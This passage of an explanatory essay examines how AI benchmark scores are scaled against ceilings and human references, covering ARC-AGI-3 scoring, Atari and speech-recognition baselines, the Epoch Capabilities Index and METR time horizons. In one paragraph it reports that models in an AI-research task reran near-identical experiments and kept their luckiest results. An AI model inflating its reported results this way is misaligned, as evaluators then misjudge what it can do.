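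The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. The study's method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.79, which is high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives an index of 0.01. They checked this choice and found that the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

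The index also doesn't measure distance to a ceiling. Five models that all score 30% get the maximum value, and so do five that all score 99%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the low-scoring case as stagnation.

An observed ceiling can be far off, as it was on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI's audit gave good reason to expect little more. Claude Fable 5 was later reported to score 95.0%, 14 points higher. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of that rise came from better programming and how much from memorized solutions.

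## Choosing the human reference

Every claim that AI is above or below "human level" uses a human score as its ceiling. Unlike the best score so far, a human score doesn't change when a better model comes out, but it can vary by many points depending on who is tested, under what conditions, and how their results are summarized.

Suppose five specialists score 62%, 78%, 84%, 90% and 96% on a test. Their majority vote scores 92%, and a model scores 84%.

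| Human reference | Reference score | Model's headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 82% | −2 points |
| Median of the five | 84% | 0 points |
| Majority vote | 92% | 8 points |
| Best of the five | 96% | 12 points |

The model is above, at or below human level depending on the row. A panel usually beats its average member because the majority outvotes individual mistakes. If five people each had an 82% chance of being right and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. Real panels gain less because people tend to miss the same hard questions.

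Five people are also too few to estimate the mean precisely. Their scores vary so much that the 95% confidence interval around their mean of 82% runs from about 66% to 98%, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is better or worse than specialists in general. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side of the mean would take about 70 specialists.

The choice of people to compare models with matters as much as the choice of statistic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A reference drawn from the general public would probably have been lower, and some of the models might have passed it.

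### Speech recognition and the 5.9% human

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognizer had reached human parity on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Microsoft measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Both the system and the human transcribers had an error rate of 5.9%.

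In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues got their human reference from professionals whom Microsoft already paid to transcribe large batches of audio every week. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected the errors. The researchers added the test recordings to an ordinary week's work without telling the transcribers, so the reference reflects the everyday standard of professional work.

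IBM measured the human error rate differently. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers work through the test independently, with a further quality check on each transcript. They took the best of the three, with an error rate of 5.1%, as the human result.

IBM's own recognizer had an error rate of 5.5%, which is 0.4 points better than Microsoft's human reference and 0.4 points worse than IBM's. The choice of reference also changes the share of headroom closed. IBM's previous system had an error rate of 6.6%, which is 0.7 points above Microsoft's reference and 1.5 points above IBM's. The new system's 1.1-point improvement therefore closed 157% of the headroom by Microsoft's reference, but 73% by IBM's.

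The two human figures were much further apart on CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and family. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3%, and IBM's best transcriber had one of 6.8%. IBM's recognizer, at 10.3%, was 1 point better than Microsoft's transcribers and 3.5 points worse than IBM's best transcriber.

Microsoft's and IBM's human error rates differ because Microsoft measured what a customer would get from a normal transcription service, while IBM measured something closer to what a careful person can do. In August 2017, Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard for an improved system, which equaled IBM's human result. The choice of reference therefore moved the date of parity on that test by less than a year.

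### A game tester or a world record

The difference was far larger for Atari games, where a single professional game tester was the human reference for years. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind had the tester practice each game for about two hours, then averaged the tester's scores over about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. On the human-normalized scale, that average is 1, or 100%.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the standard training run of 200 million frames would take more than 38 days at the games' normal speed. The agent therefore gets over 400 times as much practice as the human it is compared with, who gets only two hours.

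Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) used human world records instead of the tester's scores as the reference in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They also removed the limit on how long a round could last, because record-setting games can go on for hours. Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, had a median score of 223% of the tester's level in the paper that introduced it. Its median was only a few percent when measured against the records. Most of this fall comes from the new reference, and the rest from the stricter test conditions.

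Suppose, for example, that random play earns 0 points in a game, the tester earns 1,000 and the record holder earns 50,000. An agent that earns 5,000 has a score of 5 with the tester as the reference and 0.1 with the record. Depending on the reference, the agent is either far above human level or a tenth of the way from random play to human level.

How close the benchmark is to finished depends on which reference is used. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games in the standard set. Two years later, the agent in Fan and Xiao's *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) beat the world record on only 22 of them.

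A world record is an extreme reference because it is the best result among many players, some of whom spent years on a single game. Nobody holds the record on all 57 games, so an agent that fell just short of every record would still be a better all-round Atari player than any person alive. Researchers still use both kinds of reference, and Zhou and colleagues list the average player and the best player as alternative baselines for Atari research.

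### ARC-AGI-3 and the median player

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, has an unusually well documented human reference. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by playing. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation tested members of the public at a center in San Francisco, giving each game to about ten people. Each person had one attempt per game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

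The scoring rule compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a human took. Let h be the human reference for a level and a the AI's count. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is (h/a)², with a maximum of 1.15:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level the AI does not finish scores zero. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the limit to the ratio before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%. But *VISTA* (2026), a study of an agent for these games, reports that the official scorer applies the limit after squaring. An AI therefore earns the maximum by using 7% fewer actions than the human reference.

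Each game has several levels, and the score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. An AI that finishes only some levels cannot score more than those levels' share of the total weight. In a five-level game, finishing only the first four gives at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

For each level, h is the number of actions taken by the "upper-median" player. The scorer ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and takes the middle player, or the slower of the middle two. Suppose ten people try a level, six finish it in 18, 24, 30, 40, 50 and 90 actions, and four give up. Then h is 40, and an AI that finishes in 40 actions matches the human reference.

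| Human reference | Actions | AI's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 18 | 20% |
| Second-best player | 24 | 36% |
| Upper median of those who finished | 40 | 100% |
| Mean of those who finished | 42 | 110% |
| Upper median of all ten, ranking failures last | 90 | 115%, the maximum |

The third row is the current rule. The second row is the rule used at launch in March 2026, when the maximum level score was 1.0. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation excluded the top player at that time to filter out flukes.

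### Why the reference changed

The foundation changed both choices in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best player's count partly measured luck. Also, a person who easily beat the reference on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the limit of 1.0 gave no extra credit for beating it on the others.

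ARC Prize says the change raised scores by about half a percentage point, for both humans and AI. The increase was small because AI scores were low at the time. A change of reference can have a much larger effect once models are close to the human level. If the reference for a level rises from 20 actions to 30, the score of an AI that takes 300 actions rises from 0.4% to 1%, while the score of an AI that takes 30 actions rises from 44% to 100%.

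*Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that the foundation also republished 15 games on the same day, with new human action counts. Scores from before and after that date therefore differ in the games used as well as in the human reference.

The higher limit also lets an AI score 100% without matching the reference on every level. In a five-level game, an AI that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels can take about 20% more actions than the reference on the last and still score 100%. ARC Prize's description of 100% as matching the median human on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

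### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, and it accepted a game only if at least two people finished all of its levels. This does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. In the data ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

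On another game, sp80, two of 12 players finished all six levels and five finished at most one. Unfinished levels limit the score, so the average player could not have scored more than 35%, however efficiently they played. The public games are also meant to be easier than the private ones that determine official scores.

The forum user momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. In momom2's view, the rule guarantees high scores for humans, penalizes anything below them and hides superhuman performance, so it is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the reference. momom2 also objects that the paper does not analyze average human scores.

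The first point is partly right. The rule counts only people who finished a level, so it leaves human failures out of the reference, while an AI's failures count as zero. The choice of games also favors people, because the foundation dropped or revised any game that fewer than two testers could finish. Humanity's Last Exam instead kept only questions that leading models failed. Either filter widens the gap between human and AI scores at launch.

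The designers square the score because an AI that took twice the human number of actions would otherwise earn 50%, which they consider too generous if it got there by trial and error. They also limit each level's score. Without a limit, an AI that found a 2-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions would have a ratio of 10, which would outweigh the rest of the game. They prefer the median because it resists outliers and still reflects strong human play. These are good reasons for a stable score, but the reference is a typical successful attempt at each level, not a typical person, and the person who supplies it can change from one level to the next.

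The pay may also have affected the human figures. Testers earned $5 for solving a game and nothing extra for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think before each move, though some did restart levels to find a shorter solution. If the foundation had paid more for shorter solutions, people would probably have used fewer actions, and the AI scores would have been lower.

Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar ambiguity. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the benchmark's human figure of 100% means at least two people solved each task, at least in part. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the set used for the official leaderboard. Another post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives 60% for the average human. A system scoring 80% would be 20 points below the first figure and 20 points above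 the second.

### The machine's conditions

A comparison with people also depends on how the model is tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score rose to 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

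OpenAI had objected to the standard setup before. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with features of its own interface. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that setups built for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings that any customer can use are fair. Letting companies use different settings could make comparisons uneven, but he accepted this as long as the settings and costs are public. The foundation now reports both kinds of result.

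The setup that preserves reasoning is arguably the closer match to the human test, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Even so, a model can think between moves for as long as its budget allows, because the score counts only moves in the game, whereas testers were supposed to finish within 20 minutes. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a tool for writing and running code, which testers did not have, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

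Other researchers have borrowed the scoring formula and supplied their own h. The difference is easy to miss, because the results look alike.

| Study | What h stands for |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | The upper-median member of the public who finished the level |
| *Witness* (2026), on puzzle games | The mean of successful plays by team members who had not seen the rules |
| *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), on mazes | 70% of the maximum number of steps allowed |

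The maze study calls its reference a pragmatic threshold, "not a calibrated human baseline". A score of 100% means an agent finished within 70% of the allowance, which may be easy or hard for a person.

### One published method as the ceiling

Some evaluations use a single piece of human work as the reference. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new way to train AI. The human reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Most training of this kind tells a model only whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

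Epoch gave two models that had not seen the paper 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model's score is the share it closed of the gap between the existing method's score and the ceiling, which is SDPO's score.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that one paper made on one problem, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. If the existing method scored 40% and SDPO scored 50%, Sol's 15% would mean a score of 41.5%. It would not mean that Sol has 15% of a researcher's ability or could do 15% of a researcher's work.

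The conditions of the comparison also changed the figure. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye got 15% by comparing scores after similar training time and excluding gains that fell outside the task. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results. Because the floor and ceiling were only 10 points apart, half a point of luck would count as 5% of the gap.

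SDPO is closer to a best human result than to a typical one, because it worked well enough to publish. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and an ordinary researcher given the same problem and computing time might also have scored near zero. Replacing SDPO with a method that gained twice as much would cut Sol's 15% to 7.5%, while using one that gained less would raise it.

Even so, the reference has a clear meaning for Epoch's question of whether AI can match a real human innovation. Two newer models did not fully match SDPO, even though it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, so its score mostly measures how well it could reproduce the idea.

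### Guidance and cost

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and argue that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of superhuman performance. They draw on research in measurement and AI evaluation to provide a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

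Documentation is the easiest of these improvements. Anyone can calculate that 42% of people's attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games succeeded, because the foundation published the attempts. It also reported the pay, the time limits and that it excluded people who clicked through games with little effort. For many other benchmarks, readers get only one human percentage and cannot tell which row of this section's first table it belongs to.

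Testing more people is expensive, though the cost depends on how long the tasks are. The ARC-AGI-3 study had 486 participants. If each attended one session, the fees came to about $56,000 to $68,000, roughly three to four times the $18,817 cost of the 99.9% test of GPT-6 Astra. Those participants needed no special skills and spent about seven minutes on a typical game.

Specialist work takes far longer. Having two people complete each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, which at $100 an hour is $320,000 in pay alone. Two people per task would still give little information about how much specialists differ. Evaluators who test long tasks therefore have a strong incentive to settle for one or two people, or for an estimate.

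### What happens above the reference

Once a system passes the reference, its headroom is negative, and the share of headroom closed no longer makes sense because dividing by a negative number reverses its sign. If the ceiling is the specialists' mean of 82%, a model that improves from 84% to 90% has closed (90 − 84)/(82 − 84), or −300%, of its headroom. If it instead falls from 84% to 83%, the formula gives +50%.

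If evaluators clip the scores instead, the headroom is zero at both 84% and 90%, and the measure can no longer show the improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 has reached this point. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human reference. Without the limit, a level completed with exactly that reduction would score (1/0.483)², or about 4.3, but the rule counts it as 1.15. Because no game can score more than 100%, the surplus can only make up for weaker levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the setup that preserves reasoning. The rise from 99.9% to 100% gives almost no information about how much better the new model is.

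The simplest remedy is to report raw results next to the clipped score. *VISTA* gives the total number of actions so readers can distinguish runs with the same score, and *Witness* publishes unclipped scores.

Another option is a harder reference, as with the Atari records. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper tracks two besides the median player. One combines the fewest actions any tester needed on each level on a first attempt. The other estimates the fewest actions possible for a player who already knows the rules. If that minimum is 15 actions on a level where the median player took 40, an AI that takes 19 scores 62% instead of the maximum, so there is room to measure progress again. But no first-time player, person or AI, can count on reaching the minimum, because some actions go into learning the rules. The difference between the minimum and the best first attempt roughly measures how many, and an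 evaluator who uses the minimum as the ceiling counts that difference as room for improvement.

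## Turning headroom into a scale of ability

A harder reference makes room to measure progress again, but it doesn't show whether closing half of the new headroom is as big an advance as closing half of the old. Comparing the two requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores may not work this way for ability, so statisticians build a scale by assuming a curve that relates score to ability.

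### The logistic curve

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model behind it comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, in which Epoch AI supposes that a system's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI system and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, both on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

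When a system's ability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the score is 50%. If α is 2, a system one unit above D scores 88%, and a system one unit below it scores 12%. The slope is shallow when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks, because systems solve more of them gradually as their ability grows, and steep when the tasks are similar in difficulty.

The Rasch model from education research is the special case in which every question has the same slope. Chess ratings use essentially the same equation, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty.

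### When halving the headroom is an equal step

With full marks as the ceiling, the headroom under this model is

1 − score = 1 / (1 + e^(α(C − D)))

When a system's capability C is far above the benchmark's difficulty D, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the headroom is approximately e^(−α(C − D)). Raising capability by Δ then multiplies the headroom by e^(−αΔ). Halving the headroom therefore requires raising capability by ln 2/α, or about 0.69/α, whether the headroom falls from 4% to 2% or from 2% to 1%.

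This is the best case for headroom ratios. Near the ceiling, and only there, equal proportional cuts in headroom are equal steps in ability.

In the model, capability equals D + ln(odds)/α, where the odds for a score s are s/(1 − s). Halving the headroom raises s to (1 + s)/2, which multiplies the odds by 1 + 1/s and so raises capability by ln(1 + 1/s)/α.

| Scores | Headroom | Step in capability |
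|---|---|---|
| 10% to 55% | 90 to 45 points | 2.40/α |
| 50% to 75% | 50 to 25 points | 1.10/α |
| 75% to 87.5% | 25 to 12.5 points | 0.85/α |
| 87.5% to 93.75% | 12.5 to 6.25 points | 0.76/α |
| 98% to 99% | 2 to 1 points | 0.70/α |

Every row halves the headroom, but the first halving takes more than three times as much added capability as the last. Once the starting score reaches about 87%, the capability needed for each halving is within 10% of 0.69/α, and the ratio becomes a fair measure of progress on that one test.

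The rule still doesn't allow comparisons between tests, because their slopes (α) differ. Halving the headroom once on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is the same gain in ability as halving it twice on a benchmark with a slope of 2. The rule also depends on using the right ceiling. If the attainable ceiling is 95%, a rise from 80% to 90% is a 50% larger step in ability than it would be with a ceiling of 100%.

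Scores are least informative in the region where the rule works. A one-point error in a measured score shifts the estimate of capability by about 0.04/α at a score of 50%, 0.21/α at 95% and 1.0/α at 99%. Epoch AI seems to account for this in the versions of its index that cover a single field. According to the index's page, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field to get a rating.

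### How Epoch AI builds its index

The procedure for fitting the statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores instead of taking it as an input. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

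The *Rosetta Stone* paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method is useful because it can compare models even when most scores are missing. An old model and a new one may share no benchmark, but a chain of models between them, each sharing some benchmarks with the next, connects them. Epoch AI dropped models with three or fewer results because they contribute little to the chain.

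The data alone cannot fix the scale's zero point or units. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. In the paper, WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, is therefore the anchor, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the best systems would halve their headroom near the top of a benchmark in about 15 months if its slope were 1, and in under four months if its slope were 4.

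The public index uses different units from the paper, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its zero is arbitrary, so ratios between scores are not meaningful. GPT-5 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public scale but 35% or 46% higher on the paper's, depending on which of two versions of Sonnet is used. Ratios between differences stay the same when the zero or unit changes. In the paper's units, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (0.56) is slightly larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (0.49), and it would be larger by the same proportion on the public scale.

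Epoch AI says the index is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The index has no maximum, and a single value means nothing without others to compare it with.

The curve fits fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, predicted scores account for about 81% of the variation in the real ones. Some errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while on GeoBench, a test that involves images, they did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that companies specialize, which a single number cannot represent.

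Another weakness is that the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests when nearly all models score close to zero, because the data cover only the flat bottom of each benchmark's curve. The index would then overstate how far models have to go.

### Placing people on the scale

In principle, the formula can place groups of people on the same scale as AI systems, since it needs only a score. On GPQA Diamond, the floor is the 25% guessing rate and the ceiling is full marks. The experts' 65% in Artificial Analysis's list is then 2.13/α above the skilled non-experts' 34%, and GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is 2.83/α above the experts' score. On this scale, the model would be further ahead of the experts than the experts are ahead of the skilled non-experts.

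With the Stanford survey's expert score of 81.2%, the two distances become 3.09/α and 1.86/α, and the comparison reverses. The logistic curve doesn't settle which human reference is right, so the disagreement carries over to the new scale, where it is harder to notice.

Placing humans properly on the index would also require results from the same people on several benchmarks, which human baselines rarely include. Combining the scores of GPQA's experts and ARC-AGI-3's public testers would represent "humans" as a single person with expert knowledge of every science tested and an average member of the public's skill at puzzle games.

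Even with better data, people and models may not fit on a single scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that an index of this kind works because human minds resemble one another and language models resemble one another, so within each group, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. The pattern should be much weaker if people took the AI benchmarks or models took the IQ tests. If so, a human group's position on an index fitted to models depends heavily on which benchmarks went into it.

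### Time horizons

Another approach builds human performance into the scale from the start. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the system succeeds on half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

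P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. This is Epoch AI's formula again, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the capability. The advantage is that difficulty now comes from human working time instead of from the scores.

Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours, and α is 1 with logarithms in base 2. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 27% of four-hour tasks and 5% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 46 minutes. Changing the unit from hours to minutes shifts every log h by the same amount, as would using human testers who took twice as long on every task. Neither shift changes the number of doublings between two systems.

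A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, since agents usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that a system completes half of all two-hour tasks or has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project.

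The time horizon and the Epoch index agree well. Epoch AI's formula for converting index scores into time horizons explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. When the public index launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

METR's time horizons agree less well with the headroom rule. Lewis notes that on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about 6 points in the plain share of tasks solved. At that rate, a rise from 60% to 80% is a little over three doublings and a rise from 80% to 90% is under two, though both halve the headroom. When task lengths are spread evenly from seconds to many hours, a system solves the tasks in order of length, so its score rises in a nearly straight line with ability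 and equal gains in points mark equal gains in ability. Equal proportional cuts in headroom mark equal gains in ability only when the system has passed nearly all the tasks and its score follows the tail of the curve for the last and hardest ones.

So the right way to read a gain depends on how varied the test is, and the score alone gives no hint of that.

### When the tasks run out

By early 2026 the best models had nearly reached that tail. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people over eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, in a progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, wrote in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are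 unreliable.

The measure breaks down when a system solves nearly all of the hardest tasks. Suppose a suite's hardest tasks are ten 16-hour tasks, and again let α be 1 with logarithms in base 2. A system with a horizon of 64 hours should solve 8.8 of them on average, and one with a horizon of 256 hours should solve 9.8, so one more or one fewer success can change the estimate fourfold. If a system solves every task, the data set a lower limit on its horizon but no upper limit.

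The uncertainty was already large before that point. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that range are three and a half doublings apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test material for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update has tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.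 Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

In one of those tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks serve the same purpose as a harder benchmark in the Epoch index, because strong systems sometimes fail them. But more of their lengths have to be estimated, and errors in those estimates directly affect the horizon.

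The judgment tasks raise a problem that more hours would not fix. Nobody has shown that the difficulty of designing a good evaluation grows with working time, as the difficulty of debugging does. A task on which every design fails has all of its headroom left, but it can't rank models any better than a task on which every model succeeds. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine that the move toward more creative evaluations was welcome but that a fuller understanding needed much more work.

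Naam makes a related complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* about horizons extrapolated from index scores. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work, Naam argues that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than the charts imply, and that the gap is widening. This is good evidence against reading a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary work. It has less bearing on METR's own measurements, since METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

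### Lewis's argument that the intervals are not real

All of this assumes the logistic curve is right. In an August 2026 essay, Lewis argues that there is no interval scale of AI ability and that existing indexes only look like interval scales.

The argument separates two steps. The first goes from a measurement to what it measures, such as skill at answering a set of mathematics questions. The second goes from that skill to the ability people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Conclusions about who is better hold up fairly easily through both steps. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better than someone who scores 4, provided that the test has some connection to the skill. Conclusions about how much better require both steps to be almost exact, so it would be absurd to conclude that the first person is 50% better at mathematics.

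The link function, the curve that turns ability into a score, determines how large a gain in ability each score increase represents. Under the logistic curve, going from 27% to 88% is three times as large a gain as going from 27% to 50%. Lewis says that this holds because the modeler chose that curve, much as IQ points are equal because psychologists fit the results to a bell curve, and that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well.

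The table compares the logistic curve with the normal curve and the much heavier-tailed Cauchy curve. Each curve is scaled so that the step from 50% to 75% equals 1.

| Curve | 50% to 75% | 75% to 87.5% | 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 1.41 | 15.9 |

With the normal curve, each halving of the headroom is a smaller step in ability than the last, and the steps never settle at a constant size. With the Cauchy curve, halvings near the top are very large steps. The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice, but data from the middle of a test could hardly rule it out, since the normal, logistic and Cauchy curves place a score of 80% at 1.25, 1.26 and 1.38 units above a score of 50%. The curves differ much more near the ceiling. The constant step of ln 2/α therefore depends on assuming the logistic curve in the region where there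 is least evidence for it.

Lewis concedes that this problem is relatively minor for the index as a whole. Replacing every index value with the model's rank discards all information about intervals, yet the ranks correlate at about 0.97 with the original values. Changing the curve would alter some gaps between neighboring models but not the broad picture.

The more serious objection is that the benchmarks depend on the models. People write new tests to separate the systems that exist or will soon exist, and they drop tests that no longer do. If progress slowed while new tests became better at detecting small differences, scores on each new test would still climb at the usual speed. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress because it estimates each benchmark's slope, but it must assume that all benchmarks follow the same curve apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts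 that this is true of AI benchmarks. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

We can get a scale with real intervals by collecting tests that all have the same slope and fitting a Rasch model. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. But this scale measures how well a system answers those questions, and inferring how good it is at the subject remains as uncertain as before. Lewis describes the choice as one between a scale with real intervals that measures the wrong thing and a measure that applies to the right thing but lacks real intervals.

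A form of the same objection applies to the time horizon. If horizons measured ability directly, the rise from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from people, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, and a more capable person is faster by a constant factor. METR's staff were about ten times faster than contracted testers on tasks taken from METR's code, yet few would call them ten times as capable. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to ability than the horizon is, and the steep curve and the straight line in the two charts show the same progress on different axes.

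### Epoch AI's case for the index

Several of these points were in the index's documentation before Lewis raised them. The *Rosetta Stone* paper says that a single number cannot cleanly capture what AI models can do. Epoch AI chose one to find out whether the simplest version would give informative results. The evidence that it does includes rankings that match users' experience of the models, and a steady rise in capability over time even though the fitting procedure had no information about dates. An appendix relaxes the assumption about the curve.

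The rankings support only the order of the models. The steady rise is more interesting, because arbitrarily stretching the scale would be unlikely to produce a straight line. But if test writers keep pace with the models, as Lewis believes, that could also produce a straight line.

Epoch AI distinguishes its index from other things people may care about. A constant gain on the index may bring accelerating gains elsewhere, as with the time horizon. Epoch AI also warns that companies can tune their models to benchmarks. It still maintains that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis rejects this claim, on which forecasts depend.

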